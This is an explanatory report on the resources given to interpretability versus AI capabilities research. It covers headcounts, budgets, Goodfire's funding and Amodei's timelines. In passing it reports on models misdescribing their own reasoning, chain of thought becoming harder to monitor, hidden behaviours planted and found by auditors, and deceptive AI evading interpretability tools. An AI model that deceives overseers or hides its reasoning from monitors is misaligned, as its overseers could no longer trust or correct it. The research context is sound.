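# Resources for interpretability and for AI capabilities: people, money, compute and access to frontier models

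## What is being compared, and what would it mean for interpretability to be in time?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's behaviour from the computations inside it, not only from its inputs and outputs. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program line by line, but developers make a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude by feeding text to a large network of simple numerical units and letting an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers (the model's weights, or parameters) until the network predicts text well. Interpretability is needed because this process produces a working model without a description of how it works. The model's file contains very large tables of unlabelled numbers.

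Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. It gets far more people, money and computing power than interpretability does. The worry is that companies may build AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power between states before anyone can examine its internals to check what it is doing and why.

### Why reading outputs may not be enough

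The simplest way to check a model is to test it. Developers set it tasks, ask it questions, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Testing finds many faults, but it is weakest where the fault would also distort the answers. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay he published as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likens testing for deception to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. You may learn something from how he answers, but you would not rely on it much.

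A model's account of itself can also be wrong without any deceit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path of computation estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one, probably because it learned to explain sums from text that people wrote. When given a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

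A model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings come from the models' developers, though neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

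The better argument for looking inside a model is that it supplies separate evidence, since nothing above proves that it is more reliable than testing. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that a developer holds back from training to check the result. The comparison implies that interpretability tools would stop being an independent check if a developer trained a model to look good under them.

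### Activations, features and the road from Dallas to Austin

While a model processes a sentence, each of its units (its "neurons") takes a numerical value. These values are the activations, the raw material of most interpretability work. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the parts and steps of computation inside a model, began with the hope that single neurons would stand for single concepts. In image models some seemed to: researchers found a car detector that combined signals from wheel detectors below it. In language models most neurons respond to a jumble of things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so smears each concept across many of them. (Some researchers now dispute how bad the jumble is, as will appear below.)

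Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations that each appear to stand for one concept. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The combination is limited to a few features because, with enough active at once, the dictionary could reproduce any activations without explaining them.

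An SAE gives an inventory of what is active at one point in the model. To follow the steps from one feature to the next, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. An SAE reproduces the same activations it reads. A transcoder reads what goes into a component of the model and imitates what comes out, so it stands in for the component's computation. In simplified form, for an input *x* and a true output *y*:

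*a* = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x*), and *ŷ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *a*

Here *a* lists how strongly each feature fires, JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and *ŷ* is the imitation of *y*. Training adjusts the two matrices *W* to minimise the squared error ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues built, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the imitated outputs of all later layers, which shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. If the researchers hold the model's attention patterns (which move information between words) fixed, they can use the transcoder to calculate how much each feature adds to each later one.

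Amodei's essay gives a small example, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind it. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The traced features suggested two steps rather than simple recall of a memorised phrase, with "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activating "say Austin".

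A trace of this kind is only a hypothesis, since it describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and had little effect on "say a capital". When they instead suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features, which they had found with a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer, although the model also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

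The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. Anthropic said that a prompt of some tens of words took a few hours of human effort, at a time when models were already writing reasoning thousands of words long. The dictionaries of features are also incomplete. Amodei mentions over 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean researchers had catalogued around 3% of them.

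Experiments like the Dallas one need white-box access, which is the ability to read, and usually to alter, a model's activations or weights. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model, because its developer lets the public download the weights. With a closed model such as Claude, outsiders see only what the product or its programming interface returns. Many frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are closed.

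### Where the border with capabilities research blurs

Classifying work by its main aim is easy when a team trains a larger model, which is capabilities research, or traces the Dallas circuit, which is interpretability. Harder cases are common enough to change any estimate of the resources each field gets.

One difficulty is that interpretability can help sell a model by opening new markets to it, and the revenue can pay for the next model. Amodei points out that the law requires explainable decisions in areas such as mortgage assessment, which shuts out models nobody can explain, and he said Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage there. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts from the bank Barclays describe their method of monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Investors valued Goodfire, a start-up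 built around interpretability, at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

The other difficulty is that safety teams train models. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes researchers who develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Customers pay for helpfulness, so this work could be called either safety or capabilities, but most of it is not interpretability. A comparison between interpretability and capabilities therefore leaves out a lot of work that falls between the two. The imbalance looks too large if everyone outside an interpretability team is counted as a capabilities researcher, and far too small if all safety staff are counted as interpretability researchers.

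### Amodei's race

Amodei's essay is still the clearest statement of the timing problem. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The essay was out by 24 April 2025, when the blogger Manton Reece (2025) recommended it, so his 5 to 10 years end between spring 2030 and spring 2035. Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply that powerful AI will run for three to nine years before there is a reliable way to diagnose its problems.

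Amodei also set a company goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". The essay does not reconcile this goal with the bet. Perhaps detecting *most* problems is easier than building a true MRI, or perhaps he meant the goal as an aspiration rather than a forecast like the bet. He also called for more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and controls on chip exports to China. He thought the export controls could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability. That lead would not cover a three-year gap unless interpretability arrived earlier than he predicted or powerful AI arrived later.

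These numbers can look better supported than they are because other people repeat them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares an estimate that interpretability will take 5 to 10 years with the possibility of human-level AI as early as 2027. The first figure is Amodei's judgement, so the report adds no independent support for it.

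Amodei's company also works on both sides of the comparison. Anthropic trains frontier models and has a well-known interpretability team that tries to understand them, and the essay advertises jobs on that team. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* went through a critic's list of what the company had done to advance capabilities, including an in-house chip team and deals for $500 billion of computing power. The post also covered Amodei's reply, a list of costly safety decisions. Amodei's position gives him unusually good information about both interpretability and capabilities. It also gives him a reason to be hopeful about interpretability, since that work makes building more capable models look responsible.

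By November 2026, progress in capabilities seemed close to his schedule. Anthropic warned in its amended share prospectus that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted by thezvi in *AI #193*). Prospectuses tend to list every risk, so this is weaker than a forecast.

### The input gap and the time gap

"Interpretability is behind" can mean two different things. The input gap is the ratio between the resources of capabilities research and those of interpretability. One can measure it in people (usually in full-time equivalents, or FTE, where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee), in money, or in computing power (in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). The time gap is the delay between a model's arrival and the point at which researchers understand its internals well enough for a stated safety use.

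The input gap can shrink while the time gap grows, so the first is not a reliable measure of the second. In an invented example, capabilities research has 1,000 people and interpretability has 10, a ratio of 100 to 1. Powerful AI is due in 2029 and adequate understanding of it in 2032. Interpretability then doubles to 20 people while capabilities research grows by half to 1,500, which cuts the ratio by a quarter, to 75 to 1. Meanwhile, AI tools begin to speed up the building of AI, and the powerful system arrives in 2027. The extra interpretability staff help bring understanding forward to 2031, but the time gap still grows from three years to four.

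Conversely, a cheaper interpretability method could narrow the time gap even while capabilities budgets pulled further ahead. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neurons are far more readable than the field had assumed, and that they had looked jumbled largely because the tools were bad. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, and nobody has shown that the approach scales to frontier models.

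Delaying more capable models also shortens the time gap, even without progress in interpretability. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Those projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so it is unclear how many of the employees will work on interpretability. The postponement is at least six weeks, while the gap is years long by Amodei's dates.

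### Mature enough for what?

We can't say how far interpretability lags behind AI models until someone states the safety use it is meant to serve. Lindsey and colleagues published their circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after Anthropic released the model, which seems like keeping up. Cammarata's reading of GPT-2 XL came about seven years after OpenAI released that model and still leaves a good part of it unexplained. People who disagree about whether interpretability will be "in time" often have different standards in mind, and at least three are in use.

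The lowest standard is **useful clues in an investigation**. Interpretability meets it by helping a human investigator find something, which other methods can then confirm. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons, with no extra training, helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to open-weight models. The same neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Interpretability already meets this standard some of the time, though mostly on flaws that researchers planted themselves.

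**Reliable detection of most problems** is the standard in Anthropic's 2027 goal, and a company would need something like it to clear a model for release based on a scan. Meeting it requires knowing how many real problems the tools miss and how often they raise false alarms, in models where researchers did not plant the problems. It is hard to show that tools detect most problems when nobody knows how many they missed. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found no accepted measures of whether an interpretation is faithful to the model, complete, or useful, so at that date the field had no agreed way to tell whether it had met this standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks it is a mistake to expect high reliability, and his essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* criticises a view he used to hold. He wrote it as a reply to Amodei,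 then added a correction saying that Amodei had not claimed interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception.

**Near-complete understanding** would mean explaining nearly everything a model computes, well enough to say that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence. Nanda, objecting to Cammarata, says that a neuron that responds to pointed objects looks harmless but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Labelling each part therefore does not show what the parts do together. Near-complete understanding was the field's original ambition, but the big company teams have been moving away from it. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate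 problems, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Amodei's bet does not extend this far either. For the 2030s he promised only something like a hospital scanner, which can find most tumours without explaining every cell.

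## How many people work on interpretability, and how many on capabilities?

In late 2026, probably about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on interpretability worldwide. The leading AI companies had something like 9,000 researchers and engineers working to make models more capable, or about 30 for every interpretability FTE. The evidence for both figures is thin, and the true number of interpretability researchers could be less than half or more than double the estimate. No official statistics cover either group. The available evidence consists of a list that one person compiled largely from websites, some corrections from people who knew the organisations on it, and the staff totals of a few companies.

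### A list of 70 organisations

Stephen McAleese has estimated the number of people working in AI safety twice, in 2022 and in September 2025. His 2025 list covers 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, which includes interpretability as well as testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave well, and working out how to keep control of them if they don't. He found the organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web research tool, and then visited their websites. To estimate staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and the names on published work. He described his final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess".

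The list adds up to 645 FTEs, or 620 without the organisations that had closed. A corrected version gives 604. McAleese fitted exponential curves to the data since 2010 and found that the number of organisations had grown by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%.

He gave each organisation a single label for its main field. The ten labelled "Interpretability" have 122 FTEs between them, about a fifth of the total.

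| Organisation | Founded | FTEs, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group, Northeastern University | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group, MIT | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Total | | 122 |

Six of the ten date from 2024, and they account for 57 of the 122 FTEs. Interpretability has therefore probably grown faster than technical safety as a whole, although a list made in 2025 would also tend to omit small groups that had already closed.

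### What the list gets wrong

Anthropic's entry of 40 is the largest and one of the least certain. McAleese gave the whole company one label, so the 40 is his guess at how many people there do technical safety research full time. Some of them train Claude to behave well or test it for dangerous behaviour, which doesn't require looking at its activations.

Because each organization has only one label, the count of 122 also leaves out interpretability researchers at other companies. McAleese put Google DeepMind under miscellaneous safety research, with 30 FTEs, and OpenAI under language-model safety, with 15. Google DeepMind has an interpretability team, and eight people signed its December 2025 announcement of a more practical direction. One reader of the list thought the company's total safety staff had already passed 40.

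Some mistakes affect the total for technical safety but not the 122. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, which McAleese said was an error. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group in Berkeley, wrote that it had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list gives 10. CHAI is not an interpretability group, but the correction shows how many people a count based on websites can miss, even at an organisation on the list.

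Relying on websites can also make the count too high. In a separate list of people in AI policy and governance, McAleese credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge with 25. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work dealt with the risks from very powerful AI.

The CHAI researcher also raised a more basic objection, that McAleese had counted only people at self-described AI safety organisations, while many others do the same work in ordinary university departments. McAleese agreed.

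McAleese's list omits some institutions whose researchers work on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems, has co-authors from three of them: Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University, Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne and Atticus Geiger of the Pr(AI)²R group. China is also almost absent. The technical list has one Chinese university group, at Peking University, and it is labelled as language-model safety.

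McAleese's definition of AI safety also excludes some people who work on interpretability. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and in 2025 he looked for organisations that contribute to the safety of very general AI systems. A bank analyst who examines a model's activations to satisfy a regulator is doing interpretability, but falls outside both counts.

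### How large is the undercount?

McAleese's first count, from 2022, gives one way to estimate how many people the 2025 list misses. He estimated that there were 277 technical safety researchers, with a range from 99 to 558, and rounded this to 300. The total included 80 people (29%) in a row called "Other", for independent researchers, students and academics outside the named groups. He filled this row by looking up each person who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish. The 2025 list has no such row, though it names a few individuals. If it misses the same proportion, the real total is about 1.4 times the listed one, not counting university groups that never post on the forum.

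Another reader noticed that the 2025 count raised the figures for earlier years. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his 2025 graph shows more than 100 for that year. The reader inferred that McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, and that the current count is probably too low by a similar margin, so the true number would be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

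McAleese also changed his model, which weakens this inference. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size. In 2025 he used each organisation's current size for every year since its founding, so his model counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. That change raises the figures for past years but is not evidence that the current count leaves people out.

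It also makes growth look slower than it was. The 2022 model gave growth of 28% a year, compared with 21% in 2025. The headline totals rose from 300 to 620 in three years, or about 27% a year, but part of that increase comes from a more complete list.

### From 122 to a range for late 2026

An estimate for November 2026 has to correct the starting count, allow for people missing from the list, and add some growth for the fourteen months since McAleese published it.

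| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count, September 2025 | 110 | 142 | 167 |
| Allowance for missing people | × 1 | × 1.75 | × 3 |
| Growth to November 2026 | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | × 1.5 |
| FTEs in interpretability | about 140 | about 310 | about 750 |

The low starting count includes only half of Anthropic's 40 people, on the assumption that the rest don't work on interpretability, plus the eight people who signed Google DeepMind's announcement. The middle count includes all 40, plus 20 for Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. The high count includes every safety researcher McAleese found at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is certainly too many but makes up for leaving out teams at other developers.

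To account for missing people, the middle column multiplies the factor of 1.4 from the 2022 count by 1.25 for university and Chinese groups. The 1.25 is a guess. The product, 1.75, happens to be halfway between the 1.5 and 2 that the reader suggested. The high column assumes two unlisted people work on interpretability for every listed one, which is possible if most of the field works at universities. The low and middle columns use McAleese's 21% yearly growth, and the high column allows for the burst of new organisations in 2024.

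Other kinds of evidence can't replace the list, because most of them count something other than full-time work:

- Thirty fellows on a training programme who each work for three months make only 7.5 FTEs.
- A paper with ten authors may represent two people's full-time work and some advice from the other eight, and many of the same names will be on the next paper.
- Workshop submissions would be the best way to find academics, but they have the same problem, since a doctoral student may submit one interpretability paper between two on other subjects.
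- Job advertisements, like those in Amodei's essay, show posts that a company hopes to fill.

*Field Guide* (2026), an online introduction to mechanistic interpretability, gives a higher number at the top, "~500+ researchers", with no source beside it. This would fall between the middle and high estimates if each researcher worked full time on the subject, but many probably don't.

The shift to more practical work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic could lower all of these numbers. A researcher who switches from tracing features to studying what models write in their chain of thought no longer works on interpretability in the strict sense, even if the team keeps its name.

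### How many of a company's staff improve its models?

Capabilities researchers are hard to count. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its staff numbers in order to sell shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a factor of 2.7 a year. An earlier report by The Information, apparently from 2023, said that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within a year, while OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770.

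An interpretability team can grow quickly and still shrink as a share of its company. The 40 people McAleese counted were equal to about 4% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024, and 4% of today's workforce would be more than 200 people. This comparison is rough, because he made his count nine months after that date and not all of the 40 do interpretability.

Much of Anthropic's growth has been outside research. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (September 2025) reported that the company planned to make its applied AI team five times larger that year to meet demand from customers abroad. The company had gone from under 1,000 business customers to more than 300,000 in two years. A company with that many customers needs people for sales, support, billing and contracts, so counting all 5,300 employees as capabilities researchers would greatly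 overstate their number.

The share who do improve the models is a matter of judgement, but 20% to 50% is a reasonable range. The midpoint, 35%, gives Anthropic about 1,900 capabilities researchers and engineers. That count includes people who build training systems and datasets as well as those who design models, but excludes safety staff.

Figures for the other developers are older or hidden inside larger totals. In 2025, one of McAleese's readers quoted a source that put OpenAI at about 3,000 employees, up from about 300 in 2021. Alphabet and Meta publish staff totals that include Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, but also cover advertising and many other products. xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team add to the total, though a few of the Chinese teams have built strong models with small staffs.

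We can still estimate a rough total from Anthropic's headcount. If the leading developers together employ five times as many people as Anthropic, or 26,500, and 35% of them improve models, there are about 9,300 capabilities researchers. The total falls to about 3,200 with three times Anthropic's headcount and a share of 20%, and rises to about 21,000 with eight times its headcount and a share of 50%. The share may well be higher at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, because other parts of Google do much of the selling.

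These figures count only people, but OpenAI's research organisation now runs 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, according to the news agency ANI.

### Thirty to one, give or take

Dividing 9,300 by 310 gives the ratio of 30 to 1. Combining the low and high estimates in the most extreme ways gives 4 to 1 and about 150 to 1, but each extreme requires every guess to be wrong in the direction that pushes the ratio toward it. Changing one assumption at a time, with the rest at their middle values, gives a more useful range of roughly 15 to 1 to 50 to 1.

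| Assumption changed | Values tried | Capabilities researchers per interpretability researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for missing interpretability researchers | × 1 to × 3 | 52 to 17 |
| Combined staff of the leading developers | 3 to 8 Anthropics | 18 to 48 |
| Share of that staff who improve models | 20% to 50% | 17 to 43 |
| Starting count for interpretability | 110 to 167 | 39 to 25 |

The estimate depends most on the number of unlisted interpretability researchers, and almost as much on the size of the other AI companies. A good survey of university groups would therefore improve the estimate more than rechecking Anthropic's figure of 40.

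This comparison somewhat understates the gap, because the 310 include academics and independent researchers while the 9,300 work only at leading companies. The gap looks wider within Anthropic. If McAleese's 40 have grown at the same 21% a year, the company has 1,900 people working on capabilities and about 50 on interpretability, a ratio of 37 to 1. If only half of the original 40 worked on interpretability, the ratio is about 74 to 1.

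Defining capabilities researchers more broadly gives a far more lopsided ratio. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote on Twitter that about 100 people worked on AI safety and more than 100,000 on AI capabilities, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. He later said that he had written the thread off the top of his head and had missed a year of growth, and he raised the safety figure to 300. That correction alone lowers the ratio to about 330 to 1. Both ratios cover all of technical safety, not just interpretability.

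McAleese thought Todd's figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers was much too high, because McAleese would count only people whose work advances the best models. They disagree partly about what "capabilities researcher" means. The figure makes sense if it includes everyone who does some kind of AI research, such as a student improving a method for recognising crop diseases. By that count, there are more than 320 capabilities researchers for each of the 310 interpretability researchers.

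The narrower figure is more informative for the worry about timing, because people at the leading developers have the most influence on when more powerful models arrive. It still leaves out some of the labour behind new models, since these developers also use outside work from published papers and free software.

The ratio has probably been getting worse. One of McAleese's readers compared his 21% growth rate for the safety field with the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years, and concluded that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. Papers are a poor measure of work at companies that don't publish everything they discover. But OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and 2025, or nearly 80% a year. Even if a good part of that growth was in sales and support, its research staff probably grew faster than the safety field.

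### How people enter the field, and where they go

Many people enter interpretability through short training programmes. The best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. One reader of McAleese's first count recalled that MATS had about 6 mentors and 31 fellows across all subjects in the summer of 2022. In 2025 McAleese counted 20 FTEs at MATS, 18 at Constellation (a research centre in Berkeley), and 10 at LISA (a London centre) and its related programmes. He put all three in his miscellaneous category, so the 122 excludes any interpretability work their fellows do.

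Programmes like these can train more people than the field has jobs for. One class had 31 people, about twice the 15 technical safety researchers McAleese estimated Anthropic had in 2022, and most of a class must find work elsewhere or continue independently. In notes on McAleese's count, the same reader described Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, as an independent researcher.

Universities also lose researchers to companies in mid-career. Thomas Fel spent two years as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, where he studied how large vision models represent images, and then left for Goodfire. In the Harvard Gazette interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, he calls these models a "glass box" because researchers can see every number inside them but don't yet know what the numbers mean. According to a footnote in the review by Sharkey and colleagues, at least one contributor joined Anthropic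 after doing the work.

Moves like Fel's can make the field appear to grow when it hasn't. McAleese's list includes Goodfire but not the Kempner Institute, so a new count by the same method would include one more interpretability researcher, even though the worldwide total hasn't changed. If many academics have made the same move, some of the growth in the listed organisations is a transfer from places that nobody counted.

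Money is one reason researchers move from universities to AI companies. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, to sell about $4.66 billion of shares, IBTimes UK reports. Universities can't offer comparable payouts, nor can they give researchers the weights of closed frontier models.

The coming share sale could also send people the other way. Once Anthropic is listed, certain employees and former employees will be able to sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Some who joined early may then have enough money to start their own interpretability group or to stop working. The filing doesn't show how the shares are divided among staff, so it is hard to guess how many.

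People also move within companies. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees to safety projects in late 2026. If a third of them went to interpretability, they would nearly double the 40 on McAleese's list. But they would need time to learn the methods, and they could return to their old jobs when the company resumes training its next model.

### Does a headcount measure the right thing?

Three hundred people is very few compared with some other large efforts. One reader compared McAleese's totals with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in British green jobs in 2023. McAleese replied that the answer depends on the comparison, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one. He thought that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, based on the sizes of historical projects he had looked up with ChatGPT.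 The reader answered that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. If interpretability needs a few thousand people of its own, it is several times too small even on McAleese's more relaxed view.

How much more work would extra people produce? In 2022 McAleese approached this with Lotka's law, an old rule about how many papers scientists write. It gives the number of people *Y* who have published *X* items as

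*Y* = *C* / *X*<sup>*n*</sup>

where *C* is the number of people with a single item and *n* is a constant, usually about 2. For posts on the Alignment Forum he found that *n* = 2.3 fitted best. With *C* = 80, the formula gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. He then doubled *C* and found that the total number of posts doubled too, and concluded that a field's output rises in proportion to its size.

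But the formula guarantees that result. Each term in the sum contains *C*, so doubling *C* would double the total even if newcomers only repeated each other's experiments. McAleese did warn that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra researchers help most when a large problem can be split into parts for separate teams.

Researchers' output is uneven, as Lotka's law describes, and this may matter more than the doubling. McAleese first used a cruder rule, Price's law, under which half of a field's work comes from the square root of its number of members. He dropped it after a reader told him that Lotka's law was more accurate. Taken literally, Price's law would mean that about 18 of 310 people do half of the work in interpretability. The exact number is unreliable, but if output is even roughly that concentrated, a few experienced researchers changing jobs could affect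 the field more than a class of new fellows.

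## How much money goes to each?

Interpretability probably receives between $70 million and $700 million a year worldwide, and the leading AI companies probably spend between $24 billion and $95 billion a year on making models more capable. Taking the middle of each range, capabilities work gets about 200 times as much money as interpretability, compared with about 30 times as many researchers. Computing power explains most of the difference, since it costs Anthropic several times as much as the researchers who use it.

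Capabilities spending became much easier to estimate on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The largest amount spent on interpretability, by AI companies on their own teams, is the hardest to estimate because no company is known to publish its interpretability team's budget.

### What the companies' own teams cost

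The only way to estimate these budgets is to multiply the number of people by a cost per person. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI probably have between 35 and 130 interpretability researchers. This range is based on McAleese's figures for the three companies and uses the same low and high assumptions as the worldwide headcount.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough upper limit on the cost per employee. Figures from The Indian Express (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) imply that the company spent about $5 billion in the first half of 2026 on everything except computing, marketing and fees to sales partners. If its staff grew steadily between the known totals, it had about 3,300 employees on average over that period, so the $5 billion comes to about $3 million per employee per year. Pay must be lower, because the $5 billion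 also covers lawyers, offices and much else. A cost of $0.7 million to $2 million per researcher, including shares and overheads, seems reasonable.

Anthropic spends about $6 million a year on computing power for each of its roughly 1,900 capabilities researchers. Interpretability researchers probably need less because they mostly study models that already exist. My guess is $0.2 million to $2 million each.

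| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People in company interpretability teams | 35 | 130 |
| Pay and overheads per person, per year | $0.7 million | $2 million |
| Computing power per person, per year | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Total per year | $32 million | $520 million |

The high total is sixteen times the low one, but it is still less than 5% of what Anthropic alone spends on research computing in a year.

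### Goodfire's $150 million

Venture capital is the most visible source of money for interpretability, and most of it has gone to one company, Goodfire. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, although the headline gives the sum as $125 million. B Capital led the round, and other investors included Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Goodfire had raised $50 million less than a year earlier.

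Goodfire's valuation is a poor measure of its research spending. Investors paid $150 million for about 12% of the company, assuming the valuation includes the new money, which values the whole company at $1.25 billion. The other $1.1 billion is the value of shares that founders, staff and earlier investors hold, not money that Goodfire can spend.

The $150 million is cash, but a start-up usually makes a round last two or three years, which would mean spending $50 million to $75 million a year. Some of that will pay for work other than interpretability research. Goodfire told investors that it would also build its main product and expand its partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. It has worked with the Mayo Clinic, and it found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model that the company Prima Mente built. It also retrains models by targeting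 parts of their internals, which uses interpretability but could equally count as capabilities research if the main aim is a better product.

Anthropic's finances show how much capital raised can differ from spending. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026. It still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The $9.4 billion difference understates its spending, because customers' payments covered most of its costs. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in six months.

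Start-ups spend an estimated $20 million to $90 million a year on interpretability. The low estimate assumes that the 29 people Goodfire had in September 2025 cost $0.6 million each, or about $17 million a year in total, and adds a few million dollars for smaller start-ups such as Tilde and Guide Labs. The high estimate includes $75 million for Goodfire.

### OpenAI's offer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to work out why its AI systems had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on single neurons. Cammarata is a former OpenAI researcher, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability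 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarizes the report in more detail in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. A senior OpenAI executive raised the idea of buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making another commercial arrangement. The two companies never agreed on a purchase. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 and is a shareholder. All of this comes from unnamed people who know about the talks, and "explored" can mean anything from a serious negotiation to a remark in a meeting.

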